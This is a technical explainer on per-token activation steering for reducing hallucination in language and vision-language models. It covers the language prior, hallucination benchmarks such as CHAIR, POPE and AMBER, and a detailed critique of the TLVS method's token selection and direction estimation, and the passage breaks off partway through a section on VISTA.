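# Per-token activation steering for reducing hallucination in language and multimodal models

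## What is per-token activation steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model generates text, a program adds a vector to the model's internal states, which changes the words it produces. Researchers have used it to make models less sycophantic, more truthful, and more or less likely to refuse requests. Much recent work uses it to reduce hallucination, meaning output that the image, audio, source text or facts do not support. Earlier methods steer in the same direction and with the same strength at every word of an answer. Per-token steering refers to newer methods that steer some words differently from others.

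### How a model writes

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model used in many steering experiments, has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update to the vector and adds it back. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and feed-forward blocks work on each token alone. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, often the most probable, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each round is called a decoding step, so a 90-token caption takes 90 steps.

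Steering adds a vector to the hidden states at some layer, and the later layers process it along with everything else. This is possible because the layers themselves work by addition. Steering requires access to the hidden states, so the experiments use open models.

A vision-language model puts an image encoder in front of a language model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. The encoder turns the image into a series of feature vectors, and a projection maps these into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives image tokens and text tokens as one sequence and writes as before. Nothing in this design forces the next word to depend on the image, which is one input alongside the prompt and the text already written.

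### Hallucination and the language prior

In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) give the example of a captioning model that described a photograph with no fork in it as "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork." Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) give a factual example in *TruthfulQA*. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis, which is a popular myth. Some researchers, including Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) in *Inference-Time Intervention*, would call this a misconception and keep "hallucination" for pure invention. The wider definition above includes both misconceptions and inventions.

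The usual explanation for the fork is the language prior, which is what the model predicts will come next given the words alone. Captions that mention a plate of food often go on to mention a fork, and the model follows that pattern instead of the image. Rohrbach and colleagues tested this with two helper models, one that predicted objects from the image alone and one that predicted the next word from the preceding words alone. For the broccoli picture, the image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the word model predicted fork, spoon and bowl. Among the captioning systems in the study, those that hallucinated more also made errors closer to the word model's predictions.

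Later work on larger models supports the same conclusion. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that roughly half of the invented objects came from the ten most frequent of the 80 object types in MSCOCO, a standard set of annotated photographs. This result alone isn't conclusive, because a model could pick up that bias from its training images as well as from text. *NoLan* (2026) found that LLaVA's output probabilities were closer to those of its language model reading the text alone on questions where LLaVA hallucinated. *FADE* (2026) found that attention pushed towards the correct answer whether the model was right or wrong. The feed-forward blocks of layers 16 to 22 pushed towards the correct answer when the model was right and away from it when the model was wrong, though there were only ten wrong cases.

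The account is weaker at explaining mistaken properties of real objects, such as calling a denim jacket leather. In *When Visual Signals Mislead*, Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) asked three vision-language models yes/no questions about colour, material and state, and examined 10,791 cases in which the right answer was no. They measured how far each model leaned towards "yes" with the real image, and again with a blank grey one, which leaves little besides the language prior. The lean with the real image correlated strongly with the errors (rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.84), but this is nearly automatic, since leaning towards "yes" with the real image is the error. The lean with the grey image is more informative, and its correlation with the errors was only 0.07 to 0.18. They limit the claim to attribute questions and do not deny language bias in general. The prior may still play some role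 for colour, because colour words with a stronger prior also drew more false positives, but they found no such relationship for material.

Liu, Ye and colleagues propose that unstable features in the vision encoder also cause hallucination. When they added mild noise to images, about 15% of the encoder's features changed a lot, and averaging the features over many noisy copies of an image reduced hallucination.

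Many steering methods find their direction by comparing a model when it is given the image with the same model when it isn't. If the model has misread the image, it is not clear why making it rely more on the image should help.

### Measuring what the image contributes

To make that comparison fairly, researchers use teacher forcing. They feed the model a fixed answer, token by token, and read off the probability that it gives to each token, instead of letting it write freely. They do this once with the image and once with an image-ablated input, the same prompt with the visual content removed. For the token yₜ at step t, the difference is

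Δₜ = log p(yₜ | prompt, image, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | prompt, no image, earlier tokens)

Suppose the image raises the probability of "broccoli" from 0.05 to 0.60. Then Δₜ is about 2.5 (the natural logarithm of 12). For the "of" in "plate of food", Δₜ would be close to zero, because the words alone already predict "of". The size of Δₜ is the token's visual sensitivity. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, token-level visual-sensitivity steering (TLVS), on this quantity.

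The fixed answer matters because two freely written answers soon diverge. After that, a difference between them at, say, step 20 reflects both the image and the different preceding words.

### Global steering

The older approach, global steering, takes two formulas. First the researcher runs the model under two conditions, A and B, over a set of examples, and computes the steering direction as the difference of the average hidden states:

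v = mean(h under A) − mean(h under B)

Then, while the model answers new questions, a program changes the hidden state at every decoding step:

h′ₜ = hₜ + λv

The number λ is the steering strength. Both v and λ stay the same for every token of the answer. In practice, each steered layer has its own v.

What v captures depends on the choice of A and B. They can be true and false answers, or the same input with and without its image. *Activation Steering Decoding* (Su, Chen et al., 2025) uses tokens from sentences that name only real objects and tokens from sentences that name an invented one. Its labels are coarse because every word in a sentence with an invented object counts as hallucinated, including the correct ones.

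Inference-time intervention, introduced in 2023, is an early and influential version. Li, Patel and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on each attention head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe reached 83.3% accuracy. The probes did about 40 percentage points better than the model's own written answers, which they took as a sign that the model contains information it doesn't use in its answers. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because random guessing gets 50% on the probe's task. They selected the heads with the best probes and shifted each one's output along the line from the false average to the true average at every new token. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, truthfulness on a standard test rose from 32.5% to 65.1%, but stronger steering made the answers less helpful.

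Later the same year, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, wrote pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the final letter, A or B, one of which stood for the behaviour of interest. They read the hidden states at that letter, averaged the differences over all pairs to get a steering vector, and added the vector at every position after the user's prompt. Hallucination was one of seven behaviours they steered. On 50 test questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinated option an average probability of 0.54 without steering, 0.42 with the vector subtracted and 0.78 with it added. Multiplying the vector by larger numbers made the model's free-form text worse.

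Liu, Ye and colleagues applied the idea to vision-language models with visual and textual intervention (VTI), presented at a conference in 2025. VTI uses two sets of directions, both computed from the same 50 examples. One set moves the image encoder's features towards their average over randomly masked copies of the picture. The other is applied to the language model and comes from pairs of captions, one accurate and one rewritten by a GPT model to include hallucinations. Zhang, Li and colleagues list VTI among the methods that contrast image with no image, but that doesn't quite fit the text directions, because both captions in a pair go with the same picture.

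### Three meanings of "per token"

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) groups contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention as constant activation steering. "Per token" can refer to any of three ways a method can differ from constant steering.

**The direction comes from selected tokens.** The researcher selects tokens by some test, such as high visual sensitivity, and computes v from those tokens instead of from whole answers. Contrastive activation addition and VTI also read hidden states at a single token, but the format determines which one (the answer letter or the last token), regardless of how it relates to the image. Selection happens before the model answers any new question. Researchers can still apply the resulting vector globally, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did when they tested a simplified version of TLVS.

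The steering strength λₜ varies by decoding step, so the update becomes h′ₜ = hₜ + λₜv. A gate, which is a rule that runs at each step, sets λₜ. It may switch steering on and off or adjust it smoothly. One reason to vary the strength comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who found that an instruction in the prompt changed a model's hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others.

**The direction varies by step.** The update becomes h′ₜ = hₜ + λvₜ, with a new vector at each token. In *Tell Models Where to Deviate*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this with DARES, which builds a separate direction for each steered layer from the image features the model is attending to at that step. DARES also varies the steering strength with an on/off gate. Hu, Luo and colleagues object that most earlier methods reuse fixed vectors, and that gates that only scale a vector are still coarse.

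TLVS, the best-known per-token method, selects which tokens to steer and varies the steering strength. For example, it can steer more strongly at the word "fork" than at the word "of". It uses the same steering direction throughout an answer.

### The benchmarks

Four tests supply most of the numbers in this literature.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks the objects mentioned in captions against those in the picture. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIRi is the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. Lower scores are better. In one of their examples, the caption describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the picture has no bench. One of the three mentioned objects is invented, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1. The original metric covers only MSCOCO's 80 object types, so it doesn't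 count invented objects of other types.

CHAIR is also sensitive to caption length. When Li, Du and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption" of the same kind of image, the average length rose from 64.3 to 90.7 and CHAIRs rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. A steering method could therefore appear to make captions more accurate when it only makes them shorter.

POPE, from the same 2023 paper, uses yes-or-no questions instead of captions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half of the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen at random, because they are common overall ("popular"), or because they often appear alongside objects in the picture ("adversarial"). This balance exposes models that agree with everything. mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96% of the questions in the random set and was 53% accurate. POPE is an odd test for per-token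 steering, though, because the answer usually depends on one word, so there are few tokens across which the steering strength can vary.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 1,004 images with detailed annotations. The model describes each image, and its scores include the hallucination rate (the share of responses with any invented object) and coverage (the share of annotated objects that the response mentions). It helps to read these two scores together. In the 2023 results, GPT-4V had a higher hallucination rate than Qwen-VL (30.7% against 23.6%), but it also covered more of the annotated objects (67.1% against 49.4%), and a slightly smaller share of the objects it named were invented. A separate part of the benchmark has yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

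TruthfulQA tests text models on 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote the questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get a perfect truthfulness score. TruthfulQA therefore also scores whether an answer is informative. Li, Patel and colleagues used the product of the two scores as their main measure.

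## Why does averaging over a whole answer blur a steering direction?

The simplest way to turn an image/no-image comparison into a steering direction is to average the difference in hidden states over every token of the answer. Zhang and colleagues argue in their TLVS paper that this produces a poor direction because the image affects only a few tokens, so most of the average is noise.

### Holding the answer fixed

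Zhang and colleagues start from Δₜ, the change the image makes to a token's log-probability under teacher forcing. They use the model's own unsteered description of an AMBER image as the fixed answer.

Log-probabilities add up along a text, so the differences do too:

Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T = log p(answer | prompt, image) − log p(answer | prompt, no image)

Each Δₜ is therefore one token's contribution to how much the image raises the probability of the whole answer. It is negative when the image makes the token less likely. For example, if the model gives a word a probability of 0.40 with the image and 0.90 without it, Δₜ is about −0.8. *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) calls such tokens "image-negative", though it compares the real image with a very noisy copy instead of with no image.

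Giving both runs the same words avoids what Zhang and colleagues call path-divergence noise. If the model wrote "A plate of broccoli" with the image and "A man riding a horse" without it, the difference in hidden states at the fourth word would mostly reflect the difference between "broccoli" and "a". Text models have the same problem, because a hidden state encodes both its own token and the context. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) addresses this by pairing each hidden state from the positive texts with the most similar one from the negative texts before subtracting.

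The drawback of sharing the prefix is that it already carries some of the image's content, because the model wrote it with the image as input. Once "broccoli" is in the text, a second "broccoli" is easy to predict without the image. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) made the same kind of comparison on a LLaVA caption and found that words at the start of a sentence depended more on the image, while the preceding text mostly determined the rest. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern in longer reasoning answers, where attention to the image peaks within the first few tens of tokens and then declines. A Δₜ near zero therefore means that the image adds little to what the text already implies, though the word may still describe something in the image.

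### How few tokens does the image affect?

For both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues found a sharp peak of Δₜ values near zero and a small number of very large ones, scattered along the length of the answers. To measure this concentration, they rank the tokens by |Δₜ| and calculate how much of the total the top fraction p accounts for:

S(p) = (sum of |Δₜ| over the top fraction p) / (sum of |Δₜ| over all tokens)

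If one token in a ten-token answer has a |Δₜ| of 3, another has 1, and the other eight have 0.125 each, the total is 5, so S(10%) is 60% and S(20%) is 80%. If the image affected every token equally, S(p) would equal p. Zhang and colleagues' graph of S(p) rises steeply.

A steep rise in S(p) is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if Δₜ followed a normal distribution centered at zero, the top 5% of tokens would hold about 15% of the total. S(p) also stays the same if every Δₜ is ten times larger, so it can't show that the typical effect is small in absolute terms. The paper also defines S(p) in two ways. The main text pools all tokens in the dataset, which gives more weight to long answers, while the appendix computes S(p) for each answer and then averages.

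The thresholds in the paper's appendix are hard to reconcile with a sharp peak at zero. To build its steering direction, TLVS treats the top 5% of tokens by |Δₜ| as visually sensitive and the bottom 5% as insensitive. For LLaVA, the bottom group extends up to 0.435 and the top group starts at 2.3, a ratio of about 5. Taken literally, the lower threshold means that the image changes the probability of 95% of tokens by a factor of more than 1.5. For Qwen, the thresholds are 0.125 and 3.0, a ratio of 24. A bell curve around zero would give a ratio of about 31, and a distribution with a sharper peak and heavier tails would normally give a larger one. Some of the mismatch might arise because the calibration data comes from RLHF-V, a set of model answers with human corrections, and not from AMBER.

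Other researchers have also found sparsity with a different measure. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, used KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of just the one in the answer. They computed it for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to maths problems that depend on a diagram. The number of tokens fell roughly exponentially as the divergence rose, and the most image-dependent tokens were mainly numbers, geometric concepts and logical operators. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, found the same pattern in the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both studies used the same maths benchmark and models from one family, so they are weaker evidence of how sparse the effect is in captions.

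Ye and colleagues studied captions for a different purpose and found that truthful object words depended more on the image than hallucinated ones did. If that holds generally, the tokens in an answer that are most sensitive to the image are mostly correct words.

Some evidence also comes from training. *VIG* (Luo, Yi and colleagues, 2026) rewarded Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking for reasoning in which the image reduced the model's uncertainty about each token. Its answers averaged 1,524 tokens over six benchmarks, compared with 1,975 after the same kind of training without this reward, and its accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 62.9%. The model could apparently do without many of the tokens that the image hardly affected.

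### The dilution argument

Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to calculate how sparsity affects an average. Let δₜ be the hidden state with the image minus the hidden state without it, at step t of an answer with T tokens. δₜ is a fixed vector v* plus random noise at a fraction q of the steps, the critical ones, and only noise at the rest. The noise has mean zero, and its mean squared length is at most σ².

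Averaging over the whole answer then gives, in expectation,

(qT · v* + (1 − q)T · 0) / T = q · v*

If 5% of the steps are critical, the average is a twentieth as long as v*. This shrinkage alone does no harm, because the vector still points the right way and a researcher can raise the steering strength to make up for its length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found something similar in text models, where the raw difference between positive and negative examples got smaller with more examples, but steering improved.

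The harm comes from the noise, which grows along with the signal when the researcher scales the vector back up. If the noise is independent between steps, averaging T terms leaves a squared error of σ²/T. Dividing the average by q to recover v* then divides the squared error by q²:

- **Whole answer, rescaled:** σ² / (q²T)
- **Critical steps only:** σ² / (qT)

Averaging over the whole answer gives an error 1/q times as large as averaging over only the critical tokens, where q is the fraction of tokens that are critical. For a 100-token answer with five critical tokens, the errors are 4σ² and 0.2σ², a ratio of 20.

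How much this changes the direction depends on how long v* is compared with the noise. Suppose v* has length σ. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so random noise is nearly perpendicular to v*. The cosine similarity with v* would be about 0.91 for the estimate from the five critical tokens and about 0.45 for the estimate from the whole answer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

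When q is close to 1, the two errors are nearly equal and there is no reason to discard tokens. For example, the steering direction in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) represents the language of a text. Information about the language is spread over all the words, and averaging over all tokens worked better than using the last token.

### How much does the noise matter?

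These figures are for a single answer. In practice, researchers also average over many answers, which reduces both errors. With 50 answers like the one above, the similarities would rise to 0.96 for whole answers and 0.998 for critical tokens, so selecting critical tokens would add little. Whole-answer averaging needs 20 times as much data for the same accuracy, but more data is easy to get because the model writes the answers itself.

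*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) used 36 text datasets to test how quickly steering vectors stabilize as example pairs are added. Most vectors computed from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. This suggests that ordinary amounts of data can remove much of the noise, although these vectors weren't image/no-image differences.

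The ratio of 1/q also requires the other steps to be as noisy as the critical ones, so sparsity alone isn't enough to make averaging harmful. The proof puts the same upper limit, σ², on the noise at every step and compares the upper limits of the two errors instead of the errors themselves. If removing the image didn't change the hidden states at the other steps, those steps would add no noise, and the rescaled average would be identical to the average over critical steps.

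*Rethinking Token-Level Policy Optimization for Multimodal Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-3B move on geometry questions when the image is removed and the answer stays the same. Tokens with hidden states similar to those of the image tokens moved much further than tokens that stood out only because the model was uncertain about them. So the noise is probably also smaller at steps that depend little on the image. If it were half as large there, the whole-answer error in the example would fall from 4σ² to 1.15σ², and the ratio from 20 to about 6.

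A more serious problem is the assumption that the other steps average to zero. Removing the image could move all the hidden states in a common direction, for instance because the prompt becomes shorter and every later token changes position. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk for models that need image placeholder tokens, by keeping the placeholders and removing only the visual content. If some common shift b remains at the non-critical steps, the average becomes

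q · v* + (1 − q) · b

When q is 0.05, b needs to be only a nineteenth as long as v* to contribute as much as the signal does, and more data doesn't remove b's contribution. This would strengthen the case for selecting tokens if b only reflects position, but weaken it if b is a general tendency to rely on the image, which is what the researcher wants. Li, Kuang and colleagues measured how far the hidden states moved but not in which direction, so their results don't settle what b reflects.

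In text models, the choice of token can greatly affect how well steering works. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 512 concepts, such as fears and moods. They took each direction from one of four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt. Always using the token from an earlier method worked for 49.3% of the concepts, and the best fixed token worked for 61.3%. Choosing a token separately for each layer, according to its attention to the words that introduced the concept, raised this to 78.2%. Choosing the token whose hidden state differed most between prompts did less well, and Davarmanesh and colleagues suspect that some of those differences came from token position rather than the concept. These experiments support choosing tokens carefully, but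 none averaged over a whole answer, so they don't measure how much averaging weakens steering.

### Which methods does the argument apply to?

VTI and VISTA each take their direction for the language model from a single token, so neither averages image/no-image differences over the tokens of an answer, although Zhang and colleagues cite both as examples of the averaging approach. *The Hidden Life of Tokens* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduced VISTA, which compares the prompt with and without its image tokens and takes the difference at the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. VISTA computes a new vector for each image to preserve details specific to that image.

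In the 100-token example, using a single critical step would give an error of σ², which is worse than averaging the five critical steps but better than averaging the whole answer. VISTA could therefore avoid most of the dilution if the image strongly affects the last prompt token. Activation Steering Decoding is closer to the case in the proof because it averages over whole sentences, but it doesn't compare inputs with and without an image.

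The proof doesn't cover TLVS either. TLVS uses Δₜ to select tokens, but its direction is the difference between sensitive and insensitive tokens, all with the image present. The proof is also about averages, while TLVS combines samples by taking their first principal component, the direction in which they vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows that for differences between positive and negative examples, this component can miss the average shift.

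A direct test would compare a direction built from whole answers with one built from selected tokens, with both derived from the same image/no-image differences and applied at comparable strength. In their ablations, Zhang and colleagues instead compare their selected-token direction with no steering and with more complete versions of TLVS.

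## How is a direction computed from selected tokens?

TLVS gets its steering direction by contrasting image-sensitive tokens with image-insensitive ones. Zhang and colleagues compute this direction in advance, using images and questions from RLHF-V.

### The procedure

1. The model answers a question about an image, without steering. This becomes the reference answer.
2. A program records the hidden state of every answer token at every layer.
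3. Using teacher forcing with and without the image, the program computes Δₜ for each token of the answer.
4. It ranks the tokens by |Δₜ|, ignoring the sign. The top 5% are the sensitive tokens and the bottom 5% are the insensitive ones. It discards the other 90%.
5. It divides each remaining hidden state by its length, which turns it into a unit vector.
6. For each sample and layer, it subtracts the average of the insensitive tokens from the average of the sensitive tokens: d = mean(sensitive) − mean(insensitive).
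7. At each layer, it takes the first principal component of the d vectors from all samples and scales it to length 1.

The threshold for sensitive tokens is 2.3 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, at which the image changes a token's probability by a factor of about 10, and 3.0 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, at which the factor is about 20.

Zhang and colleagues compute one direction for each layer they steer, which is every layer except the first and last. This gives 30 directions for LLaVA (layers 1 to 30, counting from zero) and 26 for Qwen (layers 1 to 26). A later stage can refine these directions with human-corrected answers.

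Step 5 prevents a few tokens with unusually long hidden states from dominating the averages, but it also discards any information in the lengths.

### A worked example

Suppose the model writes "A dog beside a red frisbee". The image makes "dog" and "frisbee" much more likely and barely affects the two articles. The vectors below are invented, and real ones have thousands of dimensions. Six tokens are too few for groups of 5%, so each group here has two tokens.

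| Token | Group | Unit vector |
|---|---|---|
| dog | sensitive | (0.8, 0.6) |
| frisbee | sensitive | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A | insensitive | (1, 0) |
| a | insensitive | (0.8, −0.6) |

The sensitive tokens average (0.7, 0.7) and the insensitive tokens average (0.9, −0.3), so d is (−0.2, 1.0). The calculation doesn't use the words "beside" and "red". Adding d to a hidden state mainly raises the second coordinate, which might represent reliance on the image or, just as plausibly, the difference between nouns and articles.

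An image/no-image difference is less prone to this problem because it compares "dog" with the image to "dog" without it, so much of what the hidden state encodes about the word itself cancels out. TLVS compares "dog" with "a", so this information does not cancel. Averaging image/no-image differences over only the sensitive tokens, as Zhang and colleagues do in their proof, would keep the cancellation and avoid dilution.

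### What the paper leaves out

The paper omits several details that could change the direction, including whether the 5% applies to each answer separately or to all the calibration tokens together. The single pair of thresholds for each model suggests that the tokens were pooled. If so, a short answer may have no sensitive tokens for step 6 to average.

Another is whether they center the d vectors, meaning subtract their average, before taking the principal component. Standard software does this by default. Suppose three samples give (−0.2, 1.0), (0.3, 1.0) and (−0.1, 1.0). Without centering, the first principal component is (0, 1), the direction of the shift all three share. Centering removes that shift and leaves only the differences in the first coordinate, so the component becomes (1, 0) and the steering direction is perpendicular to the shared shift.

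A principal component also has no natural sign, since (0, 1) and (0, −1) describe the same line. With the wrong sign, steering would push hidden states towards those of the insensitive tokens. The paper doesn't give a rule for choosing the sign. Choosing the one that agrees with the average of the d vectors wouldn't work in the centered example, because the component is perpendicular to the average. The sign was probably right for LLaVA, because the unrefined directions reduced the share of invented objects in its AMBER descriptions from 12.0% to 7.4%.

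Zhang and colleagues don't report how well the d vectors agree with each other, which would help to know. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering text models worked better when the differences from individual training examples pointed in similar directions. High agreement would also make the uncentered component nearly the same as the average, so the choice between them would hardly matter.

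The last missing detail is which hidden state to record for each token. Δₜ describes a prediction, and the model predicts "dog" from the hidden state of the word before it, "A". The program could record the state of "dog" itself, as in the worked example, or the state that predicts it. The state at the first "A" goes in the insensitive group if the program records each token's own state, but in the sensitive group if it records the predicting state, because the model uses it to predict "dog".

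The paper describes the recorded hidden states as "corresponding to" the reference answer, which suggests they are the tokens' own states rather than the states that predict those tokens. The predicting states would be a better match, because steering changes the state that is about to produce the next token. If Zhang and colleagues recorded the tokens' own states, TLVS learns its direction from hidden states just after an image-dependent word but applies it just before one.

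A reader could answer all of these questions from the code. Zhang and colleagues write that they will release it with their configuration files, but their conference slides link only to the paper and a personal homepage.

### Which tokens does the image affect?

Because step 4 ignores the sign of Δₜ, the sensitive group can contain both words that the image makes more likely and words that it makes less likely. This looks like a serious flaw, because a word that the model writes even though the image makes it less likely is a good candidate for a hallucination, and TLVS would steer towards it.

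In practice, such words should be rare in the sensitive group. For LLaVA, a token gets in this way only if its Δₜ is −2.3 or lower. Since its probability without the image is at most 1, its probability with the image is at most about 0.1. For Qwen the limit is 0.05. If the model always writes its most probable token, this can happen only when no token has more than a 10% chance (5% for Qwen). Random sampling would let in more of these words. Keeping only tokens with a positive Δₜ would remove them all.

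Word class is a bigger concern. In *A Grounded Typology of Word Classes*, Haley, Goldwater and Ponti (2024) measured essentially the same quantity as Δₜ for captions in 30 languages to find out which kinds of words convey an image's content. Content words such as nouns, adjectives and verbs scored higher on average than function words such as articles and prepositions. Nouns scored highest, followed by adjectives, then verbs. Ye and colleagues found a similar split in answers to maths problems, where numbers, geometric terms, verbs and adjectives depended more on the image than function words did.

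However, most function words carried some information about the image, and nouns varied widely in how much they carried. "Zebra" scored higher than "woman" because it is harder to guess without the picture. "Photo" scored very low because so many captions begin with "A photo of".

*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) reports surprisal with and without the image for one real caption, "A polar bear is swimming". Because surprisal is the negative log-probability, Δₜ is the value without the image minus the value with it.

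| Word | Surprisal without image | Surprisal with image | Δₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.34 | 10.45 | −0.11 |
| polar | 7.87 | 0.49 | 7.38 |
| bear | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| is | 0.98 | 1.43 | −0.45 |
| swimming | 2.95 | 0.39 | 2.56 |

The least sensitive word is the noun "bear", which names the main object in the picture but is almost certain to follow "polar". The insensitive group in TLVS therefore probably includes some nouns, though much of it is likely function words.

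Haley and colleagues' vision-language model, PaliGemma, behaved degenerately without an image, so they fine-tuned a text-only version on captions before comparing the two. They warn that a text model unused to captions can underestimate the probability of some words, which makes the image look more informative than it is. The TLVS paper doesn't mention taking this precaution. If LLaVA works poorly without an image, even ordinary words could have a sizeable Δₜ, which might be why its insensitive group extends as far as 0.435.

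### How much data does it take?

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 to 500 RLHF-V samples to tell sensitive tokens from insensitive ones, and tested it on a fixed set of 500 samples. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random sensitive token higher than a random insensitive one, and is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Training samples | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
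|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.9585 | 0.879 |
| 100 | 0.9672 | 0.900 |
| 250 | 0.9762 | 0.919 |
| 500 | 0.9863 | 0.941 |

They conclude that a small sample is enough to learn the difference between "visual" and "non-visual" tokens, and that more data makes the result more stable without changing the pattern. The first claim is plausible because each sample contains many tokens. If answers average 90 tokens, 50 samples provide about 225 tokens for each group.

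The second part of the claim needs different evidence, because a classifier can become more accurate whether it relies on the same pattern or a new one. Comparing the steering directions computed from 50 and 500 samples would test this part directly. The paper also omits the type of classifier, its inputs, the layer they came from, and whether the test samples overlapped with the training samples. The task is easier than separating tokens in general, because it leaves out the middle 90%.

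Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the classifier detects reliance on the image. Suppose 95% of the sensitive tokens are content words and 95% of the insensitive tokens are function words. A classifier that uses only word class would have an AUROC of 0.95, close to the result with 50 samples. These percentages are hypothetical, and examples like "bear" suggest that the real ones could be lower. Zhang and colleagues could test how well word class alone predicts sensitivity by tagging the tokens and training a classifier on only the tags.

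Hidden states contain plenty of information about word class. A token's own state encodes which word it is. The state used to predict the token also differs by word class, because function words become the model's top prediction at earlier layers than content words do. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compared the most probable token at each layer with the model's final choice. At layer 10, the two were almost twice as likely to match when the final choice was a function word or punctuation as when it was a content word. A classifier could use this difference without any information about the image.

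High separability is some evidence that steering will have an effect. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better on datasets where the positive and negative hidden states were better separated, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found the same for separation along the line between the two averages. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found no meaningful relationship between the size of the average difference and how well steering worked across 50 behaviours. These results are compatible because two groups can have averages that are far apart and still overlap if each group is spread out. But the effect of steering may not be the intended one, since nouns and articles could be just as easy to separate, and a direction that separates them might steer effectively towards nouns.

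### Controlling for word class

A direction that partly encodes word class may still help, because the image matters most for content words. *IBD* (2024) scored candidate words by how much an image-biased version of a model favoured them. The correct candidate frequently had the highest score for content words, but frequently scored below wrong candidates for function words. It therefore makes sense to increase reliance on the image mainly at content words. However, a push towards nouns in general could favour wrong nouns as much as the correct one, such as "fork" as much as "broccoli" for an image of a plate of broccoli.

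The simplest control would compute the direction from nouns only. A researcher would tag each token with its part of speech, then compare nouns that depend heavily on the image with nouns the text already implies, such as "bear" after "polar", keeping the rest of the procedure the same. If the resulting direction reduced hallucination as much as the original one at the same strength, the benefit couldn't come from the contrast between nouns and function words.

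Researchers could also usefully run the opposite test, computing a direction from nouns and articles in ordinary text, without images, and steering a vision-language model with it. If this worked as well as TLVS, it would be hard to argue that TLVS depends on finding image-sensitive tokens. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into more interpretable features, could also show whether the direction consists largely of grammatical features.

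Even when only nouns are used, the direction could encode the difference between new and repeated words, because nouns with a low |Δₜ| are often repeated mentions, the second half of a compound, or the last piece of a word that the model splits into several tokens. A stricter version would compare the same word at similar positions in different answers, such as "dog" where it can be inferred only from the image and "dog" where it is obvious from the preceding text.

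No published study appears to have run any of these controls on a steering direction. The closest evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that truthful and hallucinated object words differ in visual sensitivity. Both groups name objects, so the gap is good evidence that visual sensitivity measures something beyond word class. However, Ye and colleagues measured the model's predictions, and a direction computed from hidden states could still pick up the difference in word class.

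Zhang and colleagues' ablations give a little indirect evidence that the directions don't simply push the model towards nouns. When they steered LLaVA with the unrefined directions at constant strength, its AMBER descriptions covered 45.4% of the annotated objects, compared with 50.3% without steering. A push towards nouns would more likely have made the model mention more objects.

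## Can the direction itself change during an answer?

TLVS computes its directions once for each model and uses them for every image and every word. Other methods change the direction for each new input, and some change it at every decoding step. The label "dynamic" can be misleading, because a method with that label may choose a direction after reading the question and keep it for the whole answer.

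### One vector per image

VISTA computes a new vector for each image. Li and colleagues designed it after studying how LLaVA-1.5 ranks words while describing a picture. For 500 MSCOCO images, they had GPT-4o pick out real things the description mentions, real things it leaves out, and things it invents. They then used a technique called the logit lens to convert the hidden state at every decoding step and layer into a ranking of LLaVA's 32,000 tokens, as if that layer were the last one.

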